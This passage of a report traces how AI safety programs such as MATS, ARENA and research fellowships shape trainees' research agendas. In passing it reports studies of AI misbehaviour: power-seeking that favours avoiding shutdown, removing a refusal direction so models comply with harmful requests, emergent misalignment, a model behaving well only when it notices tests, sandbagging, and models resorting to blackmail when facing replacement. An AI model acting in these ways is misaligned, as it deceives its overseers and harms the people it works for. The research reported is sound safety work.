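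Treutlein then studied forecasts that change the outcome, which pose a problem even for predictors with no hidden goals, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a bank failing is 20% plus half of whatever probability a forecaster announces. The only accurate forecast is 40%, because announcing it makes the true chance 40%. If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty for this forecast is 0.24. A forecast of 0% makes the true chance 20% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.20, so the forecaster does better by announcing a number she knows is false. Treutlein and his coauthors showed that the best-scoring forecast generally isn't the accurate one. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the two close together, as long as the forecaster's influence on the outcome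 is limited.

### Turner: from power-seeking to steering

Turner made his name with theorems about power-seeking. He defined the power of a situation *s* as the average, over many possible reward functions *R*, of how much reward an optimal agent could collect from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect starting from *s*, γ is how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for *s* itself. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four rewards are random and independent, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of the reward functions. Turner and his coauthors proved a general version of this result for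 environments with this kind of symmetry.

He has since criticized this work because the theorems treat reward as the agent's goal, whereas he now thinks that training with rewards doesn't generally produce an agent that seeks reward. He has written that he sometimes fantasizes about retracting the main paper, in case it misleads people about real training. In 2022 he and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, the theory that people and AI systems have many drives that become active in different situations, instead of one fixed goal. At the end of that year he switched to experiments, so the trainees who joined him that winter learned an agenda he had barely begun.

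The new work started with a neural network that moved a simulated mouse through mazes towards cheese. Turner computed how the cheese changed the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally). When he subtracted that change, the mouse ignored the cheese. He and his MATS trainees then tried the idea on the language model GPT-2-XL. They subtracted the activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations as it wrote, which made its text more positive. In *Team Shard*, Turner and Cloud name Lisa Thiergart among the trainees who worked on this project.

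A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because the two prompts also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the intended behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over many pairs. Each pair contains a positive and a negative example of some behaviour, such as a factual and an invented answer. The method works as follows:

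1. Run the model on both examples in each pair and record the activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the negative example's activations from the positive example's.
3. Average these differences over all pairs to get the steering vector.
4. When the model responds to a new prompt, add a multiple of the vector at every position after the user's text. A negative multiple reduces the behaviour.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and three pairs gave differences of (2, 0), (3, −1) and (1, 1). The average is (2, 0), because the second number varied for unrelated reasons and averaged out to zero. Subtracting this vector once from an activation of (3, 2) gives (1, 2), so only the number linked to the behaviour changes. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the unrelated variation never cancels this completely.

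Panickssery and colleagues found that the steering method changed the behaviour of Llama 2 chat models in both multiple-choice tests and open-ended writing. It added to the effect of system prompts and fine-tuning and did little damage to the models' general abilities. At Google DeepMind, Turner and a colleague later tried steering Gemini but failed to improve its benchmark scores, so steering may be better at changing a model's tendencies than its capabilities.

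Turner's later streams worked on other problems. The summer 2024 trainees developed gradient routing, a training method in which chosen data change only chosen parts of a network. A developer could use it to confine knowledge of virology to one region and then delete that region. The winter 2025 trainees found that a capability suppressed in one model is much harder to restore in a fresh network trained to copy that model. The summer 2025 trainees studied chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They found that training a model to produce safe-looking answers can also make its reasoning look safe, even if the developer never checks the reasoning during training.

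An alumnus from 2023 and one from 2025 could therefore both continue Turner's agenda without sharing a method. His trainees may share his research style more than his topics. The testimonials that Turner and Cloud publish mostly praise confidence and research skill, and one former trainee says she learned to form her own opinions about alignment.

### Nanda: reverse-engineering networks

MATS's *AI Interpretability* gives an older account of Nanda's aim, which was to reverse-engineer the algorithms that networks learn in order to tell helpful models from deceptive ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) came from his winter 2023–24 stream. To find out how chat models refuse harmful requests, the trainees computed the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, much as Panickssery's team had done. Removing the resulting direction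 from the activations made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Nanda selects trainees partly on how they do in training. MATS reports that in winter 2023–24, candidates took a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint, and the results helped decide who got a place. In an earlier round, 19 people finished this stage and nine went on to do research. The other ten would make a useful comparison group.

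In his 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda said he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. Seven of them (14%) worked on interpretability at frontier laboratories, a count that leaves out interpretability work elsewhere. Five of his eight trainees in summer 2025 had started with little experience in the subject. Other trainees, such as Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, had written several interpretability papers before he mentored them, so their later work in the field is weak evidence that he drew them into it.

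### Evans: how models generalise

Owain Evans lists his current focus as emergent misalignment, out-of-context reasoning and deception (*Owain Evans*). In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses information from its training data that isn't in the prompt. In the best-known experiment on emergent misalignment, Evans and his coauthors fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should rule over people. In *Subliminal Learning*, a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, provided both started from the same base model.

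Alex Cloud, lead author on *Subliminal Learning*, had been a trainee in Turner's stream. Nanda also took up emergent misalignment, and his ML Anthology page lists a 2026 paper with three coauthors, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Evans's agenda therefore reached people in both groups who weren't his trainees. An experiment with a surprising result and a simple method can spread this way because other researchers can repeat it without training under the person who did it first.

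Evans recommends that people who want to join his team apply to the Astra Fellowship, a six-month program in Berkeley, and expects to hire some of the fellows.

### Thirteen trainees

The table draws on MATS's alumni profiles, Turner and Cloud's account of their team, and Nanda's call for applicants. All three sources exist partly to attract applicants, and Turner and Cloud list only trainees whose later roles the two consider impactful. The table includes three of the roughly 60 people Nanda has mentored. It almost certainly omits people who found no job in the field.

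For Turner's trainees, the mentor's agenda means the methods his stream was developing that season.

| Trainee | Mentor and cohort | Latest known work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conmy | Nanda | Interpretability at Google DeepMind, with Nanda | Adapted |
| Josh Engels | Nanda | Activation probes at Google DeepMind, with Nanda | Adapted |
| Joseph Bloom | Nanda, winter 2023–24 | Head of Model Transparency, UK AI Security Institute | Adapted |
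| Lisa Thiergart | Turner, winter 2022–23 | Senior director, SL5 Task Force (security of AI models) | Moved within safety |
| Alex Cloud | Turner, summer 2024 | Anthropic; also mentors with Turner | Possibly continued |
| Jacob Goldman-Wetzler | Turner, summer 2024 | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Joseph Miller | Turner, summer 2024 | Coauthor of a survey of interpretability (2025) | Unclear |
| Luke Marks | Turner, summer 2025 | Redwood Research | Unclear |
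| Thomas Larsen | Wentworth, summer 2022; Nate Soares, winter 2023 | AI Futures Project (forecasting) | Moved within safety |
| Johannes Treutlein | Hubinger, summer 2022 | Alignment stress-testing, Anthropic | Adapted |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Hubinger, winter 2022–23 | Chief executive, Apollo Research | Adapted |
| Jesse Hoogland | Hubinger, winter 2022–23 | Executive director, Timaeus | Moved within safety |
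| Nina Panickssery | Hubinger, summer 2023 | Pretraining research, Anthropic | Left |

One trainee may have continued their mentor's agenda, five adapted it, three moved to other areas of AI safety, one left the field, and three cases are unclear. Treutlein moved from writing theoretical papers to testing whether alignment methods work in practice. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models scheme against their developers, which is close to Hubinger's concern, but Hobbhahn's posts as a trainee were about mechanistic interpretability. Marks's case is unclear because Redwood's work on AI control overlaps with what Turner's stream was doing when Marks joined it.

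Cloud is harder to classify because he and Turner supervise the same projects as co-mentors, but *Subliminal Learning* belongs to Evans's agenda. Engels might count as continuing, since Nanda's own views had begun to change by mid-2024 and it is unclear how much of Engels's training came after that.

### When the mentor changes agenda

MATS mentor Neel Nanda says he has become more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability since mid-2024. His post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* treated interpretability as one safeguard among several, alongside setting traps for a model and having a second model read its chain of thought. Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview describes Nanda's more modest hope of recognizing 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Late that year, Nanda's whole team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,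 which announced the shift away from the ambitious approach.

The team's main evidence was its own disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. These networks learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item stands for one concept. The team first measured progress by how accurately the dictionary reproduced the activations for a given number of items, but the researchers couldn't tell from a better score what they could do with the tool. They then tried it on practical tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built from dictionary items would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The tool was useful, though, for discovering things about a model that nobody had thought to look for.

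Work at Anthropic gave them a more encouraging example. In the company's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, because it had become good at noticing tests. Researchers there took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, as did the one Turner's trainees had used on GPT-2-XL, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the ambitious methods had been useless for this problem.

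The team now begins with a goal for future AI systems, such as stopping them from acting differently when they are being tested. It then picks a task on current models that would show progress towards that goal and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to limit this to two weeks before looking for a task that would confirm the findings. Google DeepMind admits that this is broader than mechanistic interpretability. It thinks the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good working on something other than complete reverse-engineering, though it doesn't call for an end to that work.

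Following Nanda therefore meant changing topic. Conmy and Engels now do the same kind of work as their former mentor, but the table lists them as having adapted because he taught reverse-engineering for most of the period. Measured against his current agenda, both would have continued. Both also helped make the change, since *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists them among the post's eight authors. Engels has since written that a language model is usually a better classifier than a probe, but that probes take less compute and may be safer when a model's output can't be trusted.

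Bloom has made a similar change outside Nanda's team. He wrote SAE Lens, a software package for sparse autoencoders, and by January 2025 he was at Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. His team at the UK AI Security Institute has since published work on auditing models for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Daniel Tan, who isn't in the table, explained his own move in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), almost a year before the Google DeepMind post. He cared more about a model's goals and beliefs than about how it stores a particular fact. People inside and outside the team moved in the same direction, so it is hard to separate Nanda's influence from that of the evidence they all saw.

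One critic of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers can rarely explain in advance how a major discovery will be useful, and that Newton or Darwin would have failed a test that required it. Another, who had left interpretability out of an earlier list of safety problems, welcomed the change but thought the result had been foreseeable for years. He blamed the approach's long dominance partly on "genius worship" in the community. If he is right, the reputation of the field's leaders drew some people to interpretability, which would also help explain why others follow when a prominent mentor changes their mind.

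Applicants to Nanda's winter 2027 stream will join the new agenda. They may study a model by reading and editing its chain of thought, without looking at its activations.

### Nina Panickssery

Panickssery studied biomedical engineering at Imperial College London and worked as a software engineer at Stripe, a payments company, before joining MATS in summer 2023. MATS's *Nina Panickssery* names Hubinger as her mentor, but her paper on contrastive activation addition uses Turner's technique, so the official mentor doesn't reliably show where she got her topic. Turner was the paper's last author, and he and Cloud count it among their team's achievements. Hubinger was also a coauthor, and a method for adjusting a model's behaviour could help with deception, among other problems.

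The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. By then Panickssery was a research scientist at Anthropic. For a while she kept the method and applied it to new questions. Her publications listed in Panickssery, *Research*, include the refusal paper with Nanda, a study of how jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) affect its activations, and one on how a model recognizes its own writing. At that stage she would have counted as having adapted the agenda, and she was passing it on to newcomers she mentored, who coauthored several of these papers.

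She now works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, which gives it most of its general ability. MATS describes her subject more narrowly as pretraining data. One of her 2025 papers is about making models safer by filtering that data, so some of this work may contribute directly to safety. The table lists her as "left" because her main work is now on pretraining, but that label is too simple because she still collaborates with safety trainees at MATS and elsewhere.

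In its 2024 survey, MATS found three other alumni working on AI capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic. Knowing how to work with a model's internals is useful both for building models and for making them safe, and laboratories hire for both.

### Thomas Larsen

Larsen was already interested in alignment when he joined MATS in summer 2022. He was teaching himself Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesianism because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own on which parts of alignment mattered. He estimates that he learned more than three times as fast at MATS as he would have alone, and says the program gave him a much deeper view of the problem.

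Thomas Larsen's work remained largely theoretical under Wentworth and, in a second round, under Nate Soares of MIRI. During this time he also wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety. Comparing all the agendas may well leave a trainee less attached to the one he started with. Larsen continued his MATS project at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. According to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, he is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project and a coauthor of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might arrive. He also helps choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund.

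Larsen did theoretical research through two rounds of MATS and a job, so his mentors' agenda was more than a summer project for him. But his current work doesn't depend on the mathematics, and his published account doesn't explain his move into policy. He may have kept his mentors' belief that alignment is very hard and concluded that advocacy and forecasting were better responses than theorems. Others from the same tradition lost confidence too. The critic who cited Newton also wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, no longer thinks fundamental progress in understanding intelligence is plausible.

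### Timaeus and other new organizations

Hoogland took part in Hubinger's Deceptive AI stream in winter 2022–23 and stayed for the extension. While there, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped organize two conferences, one on singular learning theory and alignment and one on developmental interpretability, the agenda that grew out of them. He now directs Timaeus, which pursues that agenda.

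Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains why a learner might suddenly switch from one kind of solution to another. For a Bayesian learner with *n* training examples, it scores each kind of solution by roughly

F = nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's average error and λ, the learning coefficient, measures its effective complexity. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and λ = 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.08 and λ = 30 (the numbers are invented). With 5,000 examples, the simple solution scores 585 and the complex one 656, so the simple one wins. With 20,000 examples, the scores are 2,099 and 1,897, and the complex one wins. The switch comes at about 9,100 examples.

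Developmental interpretability looks for similar transitions while a real network is training. Researchers could then study each new structure as it forms, instead of taking apart a finished network with billions of parameters. This appeals to people worried about deception because a harmful goal might be visible when it first appears. The main uncertainty is whether the theory applies. It describes a Bayesian learner that receives more and more data, whereas developers train networks by many small adjustments that reduce error. Researchers still have to test whether the two are alike.

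Hoogland left MATS with an agenda that his mentor, Hubinger, didn't teach. Hubinger's concern with what happens inside a model during training may have prepared him for it, but MATS credits the conferences with producing it, and the agenda's mathematics came from outside the program. Panickssery tried some of the same ideas in a 2023 hackathon project, where she estimated a learning coefficient, but didn't develop them further in her later published papers. Hoogland built an organization around them, which let him hire people to work on them.

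*Applying to MATS* estimates that about 10% of alumni have co-founded an organization or a research team. The program helps founders find each other as well as a research topic. Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, because the program let people with similar agendas see each other work before they committed to anything. According to MATS, one trainee from the summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research.

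New organizations can also combine what people learned from different mentors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors, six of them then at Apollo. Four others are in the table above: Conmy and Bloom from Nanda's stream, Miller from Turner's and Hoogland from Hubinger's. Conmy has since mentored trainees of his own. In a paper with two of them, Chalnev and Siu, he used sparse autoencoders to measure what steering vectors do to a model, including vectors made with Panickssery's method. The paper combined the tool that Nanda's team had spent 2024 on with the technique that Turner's trainees had developed, and neither mentor was an author.

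## ARENA: a course that teaches methods rather than an agenda

Arthur Conmy, Joseph Bloom and Marius Hobbhahn, three of the MATS alumni in the last table, have given talks at ARENA, as has Neel Nanda. Callum McDougall, who founded the course, works with Nanda and Conmy on interpretability at Google DeepMind. ARENA therefore draws on some of the same researchers as MATS, but its participants learn from them through set exercises and an evening talk instead of months of supervision.

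Callum McDougall and his colleagues built the early curriculum from a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton and a bootcamp that Redwood Research had run for people entering alignment. The second edition lasted six weeks in 2023. In their report on it, Kathryn O'Rourke and McDougall gave three goals: to teach participants machine learning skills, help them into alignment careers, and help them form their own views of the different agendas. They hoped to meet the last goal through reading groups, talks and hands-on research, but admitted that they had not organized the reading groups and talks as well as they wanted. By autumn 2024, ARENA no longer listed the goal about agendas and was judging itself on whether it found good participants, taught them skills, connected them with the field and sped up their careers.

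### Five weeks of exercises

Participants program in pairs for six to seven hours a day, as a former participant describes in *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*. The exercises are notebooks of half-written code, with tests that check whether each piece works.

The optional first week covers neural network basics. In the exercises, participants write their own convolution functions, which let a network scan an image for local patterns. They also build an image-recognition network and load trained weights into it.

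In the second week, participants build a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and then reproduce well-known interpretability results. One exercise covers induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. In another exercise, the model is given a sentence such as "Ana and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to", and participants trace which parts of the network lead it to answer "Ana". A newer exercise covers attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features affect one another on a given prompt. According to ARENA, participants write code to measure each of these effects and then remove the weak ones.

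The third week is on reinforcement learning. Participants build an agent that estimates the value of each possible action and another that uses PPO. They then apply PPO to a language model in RLHF. In the fourth week they design evaluations. They start from a threat, such as a model that helps with a cyberattack, use a language model to write test questions, and build an agent with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software.

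Participants spend the last week on a project of their own. In 2023, one group looked for the source of goal misgeneralization in the maze-solving network that Alex Turner had studied. Bloom was one of the group's mentors, a few months before he became a trainee in Nanda's MATS stream. Several participants kept working on their projects long after the course, so for them the course did lead to something like an apprenticeship.

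### Priorities in the timetable

ARENA has no mentor to promote an agenda, but someone has to decide how many days each subject gets. In 2023, interpretability took 8 of the 24 taught days, reinforcement learning 7, the basics 5 and large-scale training 4. O'Rourke and McDougall had practical reasons for giving interpretability the most time. A beginner can do interpretability research without much computing power and quickly find out whether an idea works. Nanda had also published much of the material ready-made. They still thought interpretability's share was too large, and conceded that the field was popular with new researchers partly because programs like theirs supplied so much teaching material.

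The ARENA team planned to give more attention to other agendas, including adversarial training and scalable oversight, mainly through the final projects. They were slower to write full chapters on these subjects because they wanted expert help and because good teaching material might also help people who were only trying to make AI more capable.

ARENA has kept its interpretability week in every edition since 2024. It has never had a week on scalable oversight, and participants in the summer 2026 edition were still asking for that topic and for debate. An ARENA graduate who goes into interpretability may therefore have chosen it from only a few topics. The interpretability week itself has more material than anyone can finish. A former teaching assistant describes five or six long notebooks for its last three days, and says participants typically try two and continue with the one they prefer.

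The speakers, some of whom come from organizations that hire in the field, also shape what participants see of it. In summer 2026, staff from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute spoke in the interpretability week, and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Justin Olive of Arcadia Impact spoke in the evaluations week. Hobbhahn also gave a careers talk, as did Matthew Wearden of MATS. According to ARENA, several participants found the evening talks especially useful for learning how organizations do safety work and hire.

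### What changed between editions

After the 2023 edition, O'Rourke and McDougall dropped large-scale training as a separate chapter because participants had rated it poorly. The next large change came in September 2024, when Chloe Li and James Hindmarch designed the curriculum and ARENA added the week on evaluations. ARENA explained that evaluations had become a crucial part of AI safety and that it knew of no good course on them. In the sixth edition, ARENA rebuilt its exercises on AI agents around Inspect, which it had come to see as the industry standard.

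ARENA's curriculum grew most for the eighth edition, in summer 2026. McDougall wrote a chapter called Alignment Science, with exercises on emergent misalignment (which Owain Evans's group made known), models that reason at length, and AI agents that investigate other models. David Quarel, the head teaching assistant, added material on training models with tasks whose answers a program can check, and Hindmarch added AI control. The plans ARENA published beforehand also included pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and McDougall's team had announced only a few months earlier that it was turning to that approach.

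ARENA updates its material because techniques in the field can become obsolete within months, so someone who took the course in 2024 learned a different set of methods from someone who took it in 2026. The course can therefore spread new methods quickly, but it is poorly suited to preserving an old agenda. One participant in 2026 asked whether it should cut back on mechanistic interpretability as the industry's priorities shifted.

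Other courses copy these choices. In 2023 ML4Good, which runs short courses, asked to use parts of the material. Nanda's MATS trainees used it in their training phase, and 6 of 15 rated it among their three most helpful resources. ARBOx, a two-week version in Oxford, spends its first week on image networks, transformers and interpretability, then two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project. The schedule of its second edition had no day for evaluations, so it leaned further towards interpretability than the original course.

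### Self-rated skill

The eighth edition attracted 571 applications. ARENA's figures conflict on whether it offered 30 or 35 places, but 27 people started and 26 finished. Participants rated their skills before and after the course from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table compares their average ratings with those from the previous three editions.

| Edition | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Enjoyment of the course |
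|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, spring 2025 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 8.9 |
| 7.0, winter 2026 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 9.7 |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 8.8 |

Participants very likely learned something in five weeks of full-time study, and the gains are similar in every edition. But the ratings are weak evidence of how much they learned, because people's standards change as they learn. For example, someone might rate herself 4 on the first day and 6 on the last. By then she knows how much there is to learn and thinks she should have started at 2, so her gain is 2 points by her original rating or 4 by her revised one. Some participants in the sixth edition raised this problem. In the eighth, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low at the start, which would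 make their measured gain too large.

Comparing editions has the same weakness. The 2026 summer group initially rated themselves lower than the winter group did in two of the three subjects, although ARENA had turned away more applicants. ARENA thinks the summer group's many doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know. The winter group gave the highest final ratings in all three subjects and enjoyed the course most. They may have learned more, or been in a better mood when they filled in the survey.

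In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall already wanted measures other than self-reports, including a common standard for marking the final projects. Such measures would show whether participants can train an agent or find a circuit, but not which problems they will work on.

### Jobs that came before the course

Six of the 26 finishers in summer 2026 had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, and all six had received their offers before ARENA began. Another six were going through a hiring process, but only two attributed this to being at ARENA or in its shared office. The rest were applying for jobs or planned to, except for one who intended to work on the overlap of AI safety and biosecurity.

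| Edition | Applications | Participants | Safety job confirmed by the end | Hiring processes participants credited to ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, autumn 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 4 | – |
| 5.0, spring 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 8, mostly arranged before the course | – |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 |
| 7.0, winter 2026 | about 370 | 29 | None reported | 1 |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 571 | 26 | 6, all arranged before the course | 2 |

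Across the last three editions, participants credited the course with at least five hiring processes among 82 people, or about 6%. One person in the sixth edition also found a part-time safety role through it. These counts come from the last day of each course, so the eventual figure is probably higher. But the confirmed jobs are better evidence of whom ARENA admitted than of its influence on careers. ARENA selects for people likely to go into AI safety, and says that participants with offers in the fifth edition came largely to prepare for those jobs. They had already chosen an employer, and in many cases presumably a subject, before the course began.

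The course may still have changed some people's direction. In summer 2026, 18 of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly, and four called the change significant. ARENA doesn't say what they shifted towards. The only published hint comes from 2023, when several participants left more interested in governance. This surprised the organizers, who were trying to produce technical researchers.

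### What alumni did next

ARENA's reports since 2024 don't track what its alumni work on. When it advertised the seventh edition, ARENA said alumni had become safety engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), a company blog post that draws on ARENA's alumni page, adds Google DeepMind and Equistamp, a company that works with METR. The list leans towards organizations that evaluate models, but it doesn't include the number of alumni at each, and an employer's name doesn't show what someone works on there.

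A few participants already had a specialism when they came. Liza Tennant was a doctoral student in reinforcement learning when she joined the fifth edition, so her topic didn't come from ARENA. She gave a talk on the subject at that edition, later worked at Google DeepMind, and returned to speak about it at the next three editions.

Alumni also go on to mentored programs, including MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, where a mentor's agenda can influence them more. Several 2023 alumni went to a summer fellowship in Cambridge, and Hindmarch's team has since brought in MATS staff to give careers advice. But eight of the 2026 summer participants came to ARENA from safety work or fellowships, some straight from another program. ARENA hasn't published how many of its alumni enter MATS, or which streams they join.

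Whether the course helps them get in is disputed. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant and teaching assistant who had become a research manager at MATS, argues that ARENA works mainly as a signal to other programs. Four people from ARBOx had gone on to selective fellowships after only two weeks of training, and the author suspects they would have got in anyway. The proposal also argues that the exercises have known answers, while a researcher has to decide what to test and how. It suggests replacing the exercises with four research projects of one week each.

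An alumnus who had since completed MATS largely agreed, saying that the exercises had not done much to improve their research ability and that the most valuable things were confidence, friendships and the validation of getting in. This fits the idea that people pick up research taste by working together, which a notebook can't easily replace. ARBOx participants, however, gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether it had helped their technical skills, much higher than for statements about its value as a signal. But this is a self-rating too, and participants may not like to say that they came for the credential.

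Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, replied that his team had looked at applicants near the cut-off and found that attending affected what they did later. He has not published the analysis, and he accepts that the credential could explain the effect. Comparing the topics chosen by applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out would partly solve this problem. An ARENA certificate might help someone get a job in either interpretability or evaluations, but it gives them little reason to prefer one. If those who got in chose interpretability more often, the week they spent on it would be a more likely cause than the certificate.

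## Fellowships: who chooses the topic when a funder or a laboratory pays

ARENA decides what its participants practise for five weeks. A fellowship can support a new researcher for three months to five years, and whoever pays may want a say in how the researcher spends that time. Some funders pay for a doctorate and leave the topic to the student and an adviser. Frontier laboratories have their own staff propose the projects. Other programs bring in supervisors from several organizations, as MATS does on a larger scale.

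### Grants to doctoral students

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for MATS's first rounds, also ran a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning. According to *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), it selected its first seven fellows from more than 180 applicants and set aside about $1.25 million for them over five years. The foundation wanted strong students who meant to make the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research. It did not assign them a problem, but gave them a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable. It planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

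Their subjects varied accordingly. Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon had built Libratus, the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker, and Jon Gauthier at MIT modelled how people learn language. Ruth Fong at Oxford studied the internal representations of neural networks, and Aditi Raghunathan at Stanford wanted machine learning systems to stay provably reliable under attack. Of these four subjects, only Fong's and Raghunathan's are close to present-day safety agendas. Almost all of the seven already had advisers, so the funder had little chance to pass on an agenda of its own. But the grant could make a student less dependent on the adviser's money, and so freer to change topic.

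Open Philanthropy named 40 fellows in five classes between 2018 and 2022, awarding them about $8.7 million in all. It chose eight from just over 175 applicants in 2019 (Open Philanthropy, 2019) and four from 397 in 2021. Some fellows were well into their doctorates. Adam Gleave, a CHAI alumnus in the 2022 class, had started at Berkeley five years earlier and had formed his research interests before he received the grant.

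The Future of Life Institute also lets the student choose the topic, within limits. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* restricts the money to "AI existential safety", which covers research on how AI could cause a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and technical work that could make this risk extremely small. Interpretability counts if it helps predict whether a system would behave catastrophically in new situations. Making AI more competent doesn't automatically count, and neither does preventing self-driving cars from crashing. A student could still work on most of the field's agendas. The institute's postdoctoral fellowship works the same way, since applicants find their own mentor, who must promise in writing to support them, according to Harvard's *Future of Life Institute*.

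The Future of Life Institute's list of 17 doctoral fellows starts with a class of eight in 2022. The list isn't entirely reliable, since in August 2026 the institute placed Yawen Duan at Cambridge in the class of 2023, but the later list has him at Oxford in the class of 2026. The fellows' published work is varied. Stephen Casper at MIT studied ways to attack language models, while the laboratory of Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor in Toronto, has published on jailbreaks, political bias and whether AI agents free-ride on one another. Casper also wrote a 2023 survey of the limits of RLHF with two other fellows from his class, Xin Cynthia Chen in Zurich and Usman Anwar, David Krueger's student in Cambridge. The three were at different universities, so the fellowship may have helped them find one another.

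The institute's strictest condition concerns the jobs fellows take afterwards. Fellows must confirm that they know its view that it is "a net negative for humanity" to join a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence without pushing for strong binding regulation, even on a safety team. A fellow who takes such a job within two years of finishing must give half of their gross pay, including stock, to charity. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Students who hope to work at one of them will probably look for funding elsewhere, so if few fellows end up at laboratories, it may be because few applicants wanted to. Johannes Treutlein, from the class of 2022, went to Anthropic, though it is unclear whether the pledge existed when he accepted.

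The Future of Life Institute is taking no applications for any of its fellowships in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the program. Its *Fellowships* page gives no date for resuming.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic launched its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, who started in March 2025. By autumn 2026, it had taken on more than 200 fellows. The program now lasts four months and runs several times a year. It pays $3,850 a week in the US, or about $67,000 in total. Applicants must be fluent in Python but don't need a doctorate or publications.

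Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with the mentor. MATS's megastream works similarly, except that in Anthropic's program a single company's staff lead the projects. Anthropic's mentors have covered scalable oversight, adversarial robustness, AI control, model organisms, mechanistic interpretability, security and AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests of their own that matter).

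Some fellows' projects extended work that Anthropic was already known for. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with mentors from the company's interpretability research, released public software that produces attribution graphs, which ARENA now teaches. Their project passed on Anthropic's "circuits" agenda in four to six months and let outsiders use the method on other models. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian worked on security and built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts. Other fellows put 16 models into simulated companies, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals.

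Alex Cloud and Minh Le worked on *Subliminal Learning* with mentors who included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who was from outside the company. Evans's agenda therefore reached Cloud through a fellowship that Anthropic paid for.

The published outcomes are good, but Anthropic keeps changing what it counts:

| When | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
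| Mid-2026 | Over 80% in one earlier cohort produced papers | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% have published work from the fellowship | Over 35% joined full-time to work on safety |

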